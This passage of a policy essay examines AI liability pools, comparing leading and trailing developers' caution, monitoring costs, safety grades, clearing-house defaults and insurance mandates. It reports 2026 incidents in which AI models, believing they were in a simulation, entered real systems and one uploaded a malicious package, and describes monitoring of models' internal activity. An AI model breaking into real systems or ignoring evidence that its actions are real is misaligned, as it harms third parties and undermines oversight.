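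OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the training and internal uses the company considered most dangerous and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. The new system inspects a model's internal activity while the model works and passes suspicious behavior to more powerful automated investigators. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the report is a false alarm.

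OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers. A company that used $100 million of computing power to run its models during training and testing would need about another $20 million to monitor them. Unlike the price of a fixed-price audit, this cost rises with use, so it would not necessarily burden a small company more for its size. A trailing company might still resent giving up computing power that could help it catch up.

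Like OpenAI's pause in September, this was a response to a danger in its own models, so it is weak evidence of whether the company would have slowed down if a competitor had been about to overtake it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its whole framework, so the exception for careless competitors may also change.

### Grades from outside and criticism from rivals

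The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers on the American A-to-F scale in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts assessed eight companies using 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance.

| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
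| xAI | D |
| Z.ai (China) | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

The three companies with the highest grades were also among the leading developers, and they scored about a full letter grade above the rest. This suggests a difference between leading and trailing developers, but the sample is only eight companies, and the Chinese developers operate under different laws and disclose information differently. Money alone doesn't explain the difference, since Meta was far richer than Anthropic or OpenAI but got a low grade.

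The index also rewards companies for publishing policies and test results, so a careful company can get a poor grade for publishing little, and one with good documents may still take large risks. The grades predate most of the events described here, including Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment and OpenAI's pause in August 2026.

Employees of leading developers have sometimes criticized a rival directly. In July 2025, Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic objected to xAI's release of its Grok 4 model without a report on its safety testing, according to TechCrunch. xAI published a report the following month. This peer monitoring took little effort and may have prompted the report, although other people had complained too.

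It is poor evidence that leading developers always behave better. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 a few months earlier without a safety report, arguing that it was not a frontier model. Employees may also notice a competitor's failures more readily than their own company's. Outsiders can notice and criticize a missing report, but they can't criticize a danger they don't know about.

### Willingness to take risks and the size of the danger

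A developer's accident record depends on both how dangerous its models are and how much risk it is willing to take. Suppose that, without safeguards, a leader's models would have a 10 percent chance of causing a serious accident each year, and a laggard's would have a 2 percent chance. If the leader's safeguards prevent 80 percent of the danger and the laggard's prevent 40 percent, the leader's chance falls to 2 percent and the laggard's to 1.2 percent.

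| Developer | Danger without safeguards | Part that remains | Actual chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Laggard today | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |
| Laggard with the leader's present capability | 10% | 60% | 6% |

The careful leader is currently more likely to have an accident than the careless laggard. But if the laggard reaches the leader's capability without improving its safeguards, it becomes three times as dangerous as the leader is now. OpenAI writes in its cybersecurity action plan that advanced hacking abilities are unlikely to stay within a few leading American companies for long. A laggard could learn from the leaders' accidents before it catches up, but only if the leaders report them and the laggard chooses to act on the reports.

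This distinction matters for interpreting the incidents of 2026. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic found that its own models had also entered real systems during tests, and it disclosed four cases between July 30 and September 9. In its September assessment, Anthropic explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

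Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, but still judged the behavior misaligned because the models ignored evidence that their surroundings were real. The incidents involved both a human mistake and reckless behavior by the models. Neither shows that managers knowingly accepted a high risk of breaking into another company's systems.

Meta confirmed a similar incident to CNN in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. The incidents thus involved both developers near the front, OpenAI and Anthropic, and one that was behind, Meta.

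A count of incidents can't rank the companies, however. A developer that runs more hacking tests has more opportunities for something to go wrong, and one that examines its records carefully will find more problems. A company with no reported incidents may have better security, weaker models or poor monitoring. If a liability group raised a member's share after every incident that member disclosed, members would have a reason not to look for incidents.

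Moonshot's decision about Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that trailing developers don't always choose speed or capability over safety. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese developer had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Moonshot trailed the leading American companies, so it had a reason to want the highest scores it could get.

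But Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the possible improvement. The previous model had scored 33 percent, and the new one scored 48 percentage points higher instead of the possible 57.5. The new model was probably still much more useful to an attacker than the old one, even though Moonshot had made a real effort to reduce the danger.

Moonshot also had a practical reason to make this change during training. It planned to release the model with open weights, so it would not be able to monitor users or block their requests. Limiting what the model learns is one of the few safeguards that remain in every copy, although a determined user may be able to teach the model the missing skills. The decision shows that a trailing developer can give something up for safety, but a single decision about one kind of misuse can't show how careful the company is in general.

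### How much does position explain?

Comparing one company's commitments over time holds some of its culture and leadership constant. Anthropic made its original safety commitments in 2023, when it was well behind OpenAI commercially. It weakened them in February 2026, while it was rapidly catching up, and overtook OpenAI in revenue later that year. This suggests that being behind isn't the main reason for weakening safety commitments, because Anthropic's should then have become stronger as its position improved.

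One explanation is that safety promises become harder to keep as models approach the capabilities they cover. A company that is years away from a dangerous capability gives up almost nothing right away by promising to stop there. Once it gets close, keeping the same promise might mean giving up its lead. Strict promises from a trailing developer may therefore indicate that it doesn't expect to have to keep them soon.

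OpenAI's changes are also hard to explain by its position alone. It adopted the exception for careless competitors in 2025, when it was a leader, and tightened its controls in August 2026 after a serious incident and evidence that Astra was dangerous. It seems to have responded to competitors in 2025 and to danger in 2026, and it could have done both without changing its general willingness to take risks.

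Leading and trailing developers differ by about a full letter in the December 2025 grades, but those grades measure disclosure and governance as well as caution. The difference is much less clear in companies' promises and accidents. There is no good estimate of how much more risk a trailing developer would accept than a leading one with equally dangerous models, because nobody has observed the two in comparable conditions.

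A developer's position probably has some effect on the risks it accepts, since a company that falls behind can have more to gain and less to lose from cutting safety. But Anthropic's weaker promises, OpenAI's pause and Moonshot's decision suggest that what a company gives up to keep a promise, a recent accident and the choice of business model can matter at least as much. A liability group therefore can't reliably judge how cautious a developer is by its rank alone.

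## Which rules would stop an AI liability pool from leaning on its largest member?

A developer's rank is a poor guide to how careful it is, so a liability pool can't rely on its leading company alone to keep everyone safe. It would need different rules for different problems.

| Problem | Rule | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Small members benefit from monitoring they don't pay for | Compulsory dues for a common inspector | INPO, the nuclear operators' inspector |
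| Careful members pay as much as reckless ones | Contributions that rise with risk | Surcharges in the German banks' fund |
| Small members can't pay their shares | Collateral or a credit requirement | NEIL, the nuclear mutual insurer |
| Members pay too much of a failed firm's losses | An order of payment that takes the failed firm's money first | Clearing houses |
| Reckless firms join or stay | Entry standards and expulsion | Capital rules for brokers |
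| The members that decide are not the ones that pay | Votes that reflect both firms and money | None close |
| The largest member leaves | Compulsory insurance that a firm can't buy from itself | None close |

### Compulsory dues

With compulsory dues, firms A to E would fund one inspection body in proportion to their shares of the liability, instead of leaving A to monitor alone. Suppose the body's budget were $184 million a year, the total monitoring spending that is best for the group. The table shows each firm's spending on monitoring plus what it expects to pay toward accidents.

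| Firm | Yearly cost if A monitors alone | Yearly cost with dues |
|---|---|---|
| A | $200m | $117m |
| B | $20m | $47m |
| C | $15m | $35m |
| D | $10m | $23m |
| E | $5m | $12m |
| Total | $250m | $234m |

Dues would save A, the largest member, $83 million a year and cost the other four $67 million. The chance of an accident would fall from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, but most of A's savings would come from the small members. They would vote against such a rule, so an outsider would probably have to impose it.

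Dues pay for an inspector but don't guarantee a demanding one. Trout notes that under a negligence rule, courts usually judge a firm by comparing it with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry can therefore save money by keeping industry standards low. It would help the worst members reach the usual standard but have little interest in research that might raise that standard for everyone. A common inspector that answers to its members could have the same incentive. Strict liability largely removes it, because members then pay for accidents regardless of the usual standard.

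### Contributions that rise with risk

The inputs in Friedman's formula, such as computing power and revenue, mostly measure what economists call a firm's level of activity (how much of a risky thing it does) rather than its level of care (how cautiously it does it). A developer can reduce its risk by training fewer models or by testing them better, but a formula based on computing power rewards only training fewer models.

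Suppose a developer pays $100 million a year into the pool and could halve its risk by spending $20 million on safeguards. If its contribution depends on computing power, it would still owe $100 million, so the safeguards would leave it $20 million worse off. If its contribution depends on measured risk, it would owe $50 million and save $30 million overall.

Trout accepts that insurers would at first price AI mainly by scale and by the sector that uses it, but argues that this would still help, because competition probably makes developers do too much, too fast and with too little care. Pricing by scale would at least slow them down. But it would not help a pool tell a careful large firm from a reckless one, so A would still pay for its size.

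Inspections can improve the formula. American Nuclear Insurers, which sells liability insurance to nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers who inspect plants and give each an "Engineering Rating Factor" that affects its premium. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes something similar for AI products, with prices based on performance tests and the safeguards a company has installed. Developers would then have a reason to train their models to do well on the insurer's tests, so the insurer would have to keep changing the tests.

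Risk-based shares can also reduce monitoring. If A is careful and its share falls from 50 to 30 percent, it will cut its own monitoring from $150 million to $124 million, and if no other firm has a larger share, none will make up the difference. The firm with the most reason to watch the others might then be the most reckless one. A common inspector avoids this problem because, when dues follow shares, all five firms want the same $184 million budget, whatever the shares are.

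### Collateral and credit

A credit requirement like NEIL's keeps out members whose promises to pay are worth little. American stock-market clearing has a similar rule. The SEC, the federal securities regulator, describes a proposal by the clearing agency NSCC to require more capital from riskier brokers. In the highest risk band, a broker that clears only its own trades would need $5 million above the legal minimum. One that also clears for others would need $10 million above it, because its failure could affect many more firms.

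An AI catastrophe is so large that full collateral would be very expensive. E could owe $5 billion. If that money would earn 5 percentage points more in E's business than as collateral, setting it all aside would cost E $250 million a year. But with A monitoring, E's expected payments toward accidents are only $5 million a year.

Partial collateral is cheaper but doesn't help A much. If D and E failed after depositing a fifth of what they owed, A would still owe about $57 billion of a $100 billion loss, compared with $59 billion if they had deposited nothing. Collateral therefore works better for a modest first layer of losses, or in a scheme that, like the nuclear one, limits what each member can owe in a year.

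### The Nasdaq default

A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade, so that if one side can't pay, the other still gets its money. Each member deposits collateral, called margin, against its own trades. Each also pays into a default fund, which covers losses when other members default. This makes the members a mutual liability group that pays in advance. When a member fails, the clearing house uses that member's money first, and the others lose money only if it runs out.

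In September 2018 this order of payment failed to protect the members of Nasdaq's Swedish clearing house. Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader, had bet that the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices would narrow. On September 10 the gap changed by €5.56, according to *Deconstructing a Default* (2018) by FIA, the futures industry's trade association. The largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60. Aas could not meet a demand for more collateral, and Nasdaq declared him in default the next morning.

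Nasdaq invited four other members to bid for his trades. The winning bid left a loss of €114 million beyond his collateral, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018). Nasdaq's own capital covered the first €7 million, and the members' €166 million default fund covered the other €107 million.

The fund's 166 contributing members lost an average of about €645,000 each and had to refill the fund within a week. Solsvik and Karagiannopoulos reported in *Nasdaq's Nordic clearing buffer almost fully restored after power trader's default* that members that missed the Monday deadline would themselves be in default. A rule like that raises money quickly, but in an AI pool it could turn one bankruptcy into several.

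The members paid so much because Aas had deposited too little. Nasdaq had based his margin on the previous year's price movements, then applied a 50 percent discount because it assumed German and Nordic prices would keep moving together. It charged nothing extra for the size of his position, although he held a large part of a shrinking market.

BIS compares this with the 2008 failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Lehman had $9 trillion of interest-rate swaps at a London clearing house, which closed them using about a third of Lehman's margin. Neither the clearing house nor its members lost anything. Lehman's trades were far larger than Aas's but better balanced and easier to sell, so a formula based on size alone would have wrongly rated Lehman the greater danger.

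### What Nasdaq changed

Three days after the default, Nasdaq added about €19 million of its own capital for 90 days, to be used before any more of the members' money (Nasdaq, 2018). If that money had been in place on the day of the default, the members would have lost €88 million instead of €107 million.

Nasdaq's *Clearing Operations*, from a 2021 company filing, describes the later arrangement. Once the failed member's collateral was used up, Nasdaq now paid the next $44 million. The default fund for the market where the loss occurred came next, followed by another $24 million from Nasdaq. If this was not enough, Nasdaq could demand up to 230 percent of each surviving member's contribution.

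Nasdaq sets the collateral, and it has a better reason to set it high enough when its own money absorbs losses before the members' money does. But a clearing house can risk only so much of its own capital. An executive of Eurex, a German clearing house, told FIA that risking capital equal to 10 percent of its default fund would cost two years of profits. An inspection body for AI developers would probably be a nonprofit with little capital, so it would have even less to lose.

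In September 2021 Nasdaq also abolished a shared fund that had backed all its markets, so a firm that traded only seafood contracts no longer had to help pay for a failed electricity trader. In a smaller group, each member bears a larger share of a loss and so has more reason to watch for it, but the group has less money to cover it.

Nasdaq's *Update on Commodities Member Default* (2018) announced that Aas had agreed to sell his assets for the benefit of the fund's contributors. By September 2021 Nasdaq expected these recoveries, together with a voluntary relief program it had started, to cover about 80 percent of the members' initial loss. A pool of AI developers could likewise pay victims first and then recover what it could from the failed firm, but that firm's most valuable assets might be models that nobody should sell.

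Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, also investigated the clearing house. It warned Nasdaq and fined it 300 million kronor, which a court later cut to 250 million, according to *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine*. In a separate case, the regulator found deficiencies in how Nasdaq calculated margins and in the size of the default fund, but took no further action because Nasdaq had a plan to fix them (*Investigation concerning risk management*, 2021).

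The members would have struggled to find these faults themselves. Informa Connect notes that clearing members bear much of the risk of extreme losses but may not see enough detail about how the clearing house sets margins. Deutsche Bank was in a similar position before Greensill failed.

Electricity contracts have a market price every day, so a clearing house can see a position getting riskier and demand more collateral within hours. An AI pool could not do the same because the danger of an unreleased model has no market price. Even with daily prices, clearing houses can fail. BIS's *CCP failures* (2018) counts three that failed in the previous 50 years, in France, Malaysia and Hong Kong, after members could not meet demands for more collateral.

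### Making free riders pay first

The order in which a pool uses its members' money can also reward members that do their part. Hester Serafini of ICE, another exchange company, told FIA that ICE gets members to bid for a failed member's trades by using the money of members that don't bid before the money of those that do.

An AI pool could apply this rule to monitoring. Suppose E refuses to lend inspectors and another firm's failure leaves a $10 billion residual loss. E would normally owe 5 percent, or $500 million. If the pool used E's money first, up to the $5 billion E could owe for the largest loss, E would owe the full $5 billion, ten times as much. This is the kind of selective incentive Olson thought large groups needed, and it costs nothing until there is an accident. It would not influence a member with no money to lose, and may not influence one that doubts there will ever be an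 accident.

### Entry and expulsion

Aas was a direct member of the clearing house, although he was an individual trading for himself. Many clearing houses require such traders to go through a clearing firm, which guarantees their trades and so has a reason to watch them. Jeff Sprecher, the head of ICE, told FIA that admitting Aas directly had removed a layer of defense.

An AI pool could likewise require a small developer to have a richer company guarantee its share before joining. The sponsor would monitor the developer closely, and A would no longer have to cover the developer's unpaid bill unless A was the sponsor. But most companies rich enough to sponsor a developer compete with it or supply its computing power. To keep these companies from deciding who may enter the industry, the pool would have to accept guarantees from insurers and banks too.

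Expulsion works best when a firm can't operate outside the group. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives the example of tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all the world's major oil terminals require ships to have liability insurance. When insurers withdrew it, the tankers could not unload and stopped taking new cargoes, and Iran's oil exports fell sharply.

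An expelled AI developer could keep training models unless the law required pool membership to do so or the companies that supply its computing power refused to serve it. If the law still made the pool pay for that developer's accidents, the members would be liable for a firm they no longer had the right to inspect. If the law released the members from that liability, the victims would bear the loss. In both cases the expelled firm would stop contributing toward the other members' accidents, so a reckless firm might prefer to be expelled.

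Careful members, the ones a pool most needs, may also choose to leave if its entry standards are weak. *BIS slams Nasdaq Clearing for risk management failures* reports that after the Nasdaq default, one clearing member said it was giving notice to quit because of the concentration of risk there.

### Who should have the votes?

If every firm has one vote, C, D and E can outvote A and B, although they would pay only 30 percent of a loss. If votes are proportional to contributions, A can block any proposal, including an inspection of itself.

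The voting rule doesn't affect the budget when dues follow shares, because every member then wants the same budget. If each firm instead paid a fifth of the cost, A would want to spend $230 million a year, B $184 million, C $170 million, D $150 million and E $115 million. With one vote each, they would settle on C's $170 million, because two firms want more and two want less. That is fairly close to the best amount, so a pool that gets its dues slightly wrong can still set a sensible budget.

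Voting rules for standards and punishments are harder to design, because members' interests differ on these even when they pay in proportion. The pool could require a majority of firms and also a majority of contributions. This would prevent A from imposing a costly standard on the others by itself, and the others from spending A's money without its consent. A would still have a veto, since the other four hold only half the contributions. The pool would therefore also need to bar a member from voting on its own inspection or punishment, and to exclude that member's contribution from the total in such a vote.

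### When the largest member can leave

All these rules assume that A has to stay in the pool. If membership is voluntary, A will compare what it pays with the cost of covering its own accidents. Large companies often cover their own accidents through a captive, an insurance company that insures only the firm that owns it.

Suppose a captive would cost A $150 million a year, including expected losses and the money A must hold in reserve. If the pool also gives A research and inspections worth $20 million, A will pay up to $170 million for membership. If the pool charges A $200 million, including $50 million to make up for weak members, A will leave. The remaining members will then have to replace A's contribution. In the example with compulsory dues, keeping the same inspection budget without A would double B's bill from $37 million to $74 million, and B might leave next.

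This protects A from exploitation, but it also means a voluntary pool can't use A's money to cover the firms that most need cover. The pool's members would tend to be similar companies, just as Stiglitz expected borrowers who choose their own partners to choose similar ones.

### Trout's insurance mandate

Trout proposes compulsory insurance to close this exit. The mandate would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to certain catastrophic risks. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover, with no exclusions for disasters such as the failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with biological weapons. Developers could not use captives that insure only their owner, and their insurers would need a strong credit rating.

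Trout contrasts this with a law that requires many companies to carry perhaps $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Insurers would compete to sell those policies, put little work into understanding catastrophes and exclude them wherever they could. Google and Microsoft would use their own captives, which have no reason to restrain their owners in a race or to pay for research that helps their owners' rivals.

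Few ordinary insurers would want to sell the deeper policies. Trout expects this would push developers to form a mutual insurer, which would return any surplus to its members and could borrow engineers from them. If developers didn't form one, the government could make insurance companies form a joint underwriting association to share a risk that none wants to take alone. That would probably cost developers more, so the threat gives them a reason to cooperate. In an earlier article, Trout adds that a mutual would ease the worry that a single insurer might overcharge, since its customers would own it.

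The mandate would stop A from leaving, but $2 billion is small beside a $100 billion disaster. If a developer with $1 billion of assets caused one, it and its insurer would pay $3 billion, leaving $97 billion unpaid. The sum may also be too small to make inspections worthwhile for the mutual. With the monitoring figures used for A to E, the first dollar spent on inspection pays for itself only if the accident would cost the group at least $2.5 billion. A mutual that could lose $2 billion would save only 80 cents from that dollar. Those figures are invented, and preventing smaller and more frequent accidents would add to the savings, but a requirement that an insurer considers large may still be too small to justify inspections. The same problem weakened the nuclear scheme of 1975.

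### The 2026 version

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026 with Trout as lead author, proposes several layers instead of a single mandate. Frontier developers would insure one another through a mutual, which the report also calls a group captive. Unlike the captives Trout wants to bar, this one would insure competitors, who would lose money if it were lenient with any one of them.

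Above that, investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but cost investors their money if a specified disaster occurs. Friedman's idea of shared residual liability could spread losses that would bankrupt the responsible firm. The government would cover the most extreme losses and could ask for security measures and transparency in return.

The layers together would work better than the 2025 mandate alone. A mutual would supply inspectors and a way to charge for risk in advance, while residual liability would give members enough at stake to want good inspections. But the report's list of solutions doesn't include compulsory insurance or a ban on captives, so it is unclear what would keep the largest developers in the mutual. Residual liability might keep them in if it applied even if they left, because they would then want some control over the firms whose accidents they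 had to pay for.

### Price, small entrants and capacity

The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could judge how risky each AI company is, given how poorly they have judged the risk of cyberattacks. Trout answers that insurers can also refuse to cover a company until it adopts particular safeguards, as many cyber insurers do by requiring secure logins. Trout's case studies support both sides. Insurers have priced nuclear accidents fairly well because they knew what to worry about, but they were unprepared for terrorism before 2001 and for business closures in the pandemic. AI poses some dangers that insurers can anticipate and others that they may miss.

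Small developers would find the cover hard to afford. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a policy of a few hundred million dollars to cost 6 to 10 percent of its maximum payout each year. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. This is about 0.2 to 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue as of July 2026, but 30 to 50 percent of Mistral's as of early 2026.

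Trout suggests that if the mandate reached smaller developers, the required cover could depend on how active they are. If cover were proportional to revenue and Anthropic needed $2 billion, Mistral would need only about $12 million. Mistral could afford that, but it would pay for little of the damage in a catastrophe, and the larger member would again be covering a firm that can't pay. It would be better to base the required cover on how dangerous a developer's models are, with a public subsidy if lawmakers want small firms to survive.

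The last objection is that insurers don't have enough money. Trout expects the ordinary market to fail at not much more than $500 million, well short of $2 billion. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that catastrophe bonds could fill the gap and push developers toward stricter safety standards. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is less optimistic. Investors must put up the full amount in advance, which makes the bonds expensive, and the bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover. Someone would also still have to inspect the developers before investors could judge the risk.

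A mutual has this problem too, because its money has to come from its members. If ordinary insurers and bond investors supply little, the richest developers must supply most of the capital, so the mutual would depend on its largest members even if it charged every member a fair price. It could pay them a return on that capital, as it would pay an outside investor, which may be the simplest way to make staying worthwhile.

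### Bills introduced in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would hold frontier developers strictly liable for disasters such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage. Frontier developers that helped build the same model would be jointly and severally liable, so a solvent developer could have to pay a bankrupt one's share.

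The bill exempts companies that only build products on a frontier model, and cancels contracts that would make them reimburse the model's developer. A large developer would therefore get little help from its smaller customers in paying claims. The bill also would not require insurance or collateral, so victims could collect only what the liable developers had.

An Illinois bill introduced in February would instead protect frontier developers from civil liability when people use their models to cause harm on a similar scale, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. If such protection became widespread, members of a liability pool would have much less liability to share and much less reason to monitor one another.

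The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, focuses on federal oversight and independent evaluation of frontier AI. Evaluators with legal authority could do much of a common inspector's work, and A would find them harder to control than inspectors it paid for. But neither of the two liability bills would make a developer pay for an accident at an unconnected rival, so developers' main reasons to watch one another would still be their shared reputation and the threat of regulation.
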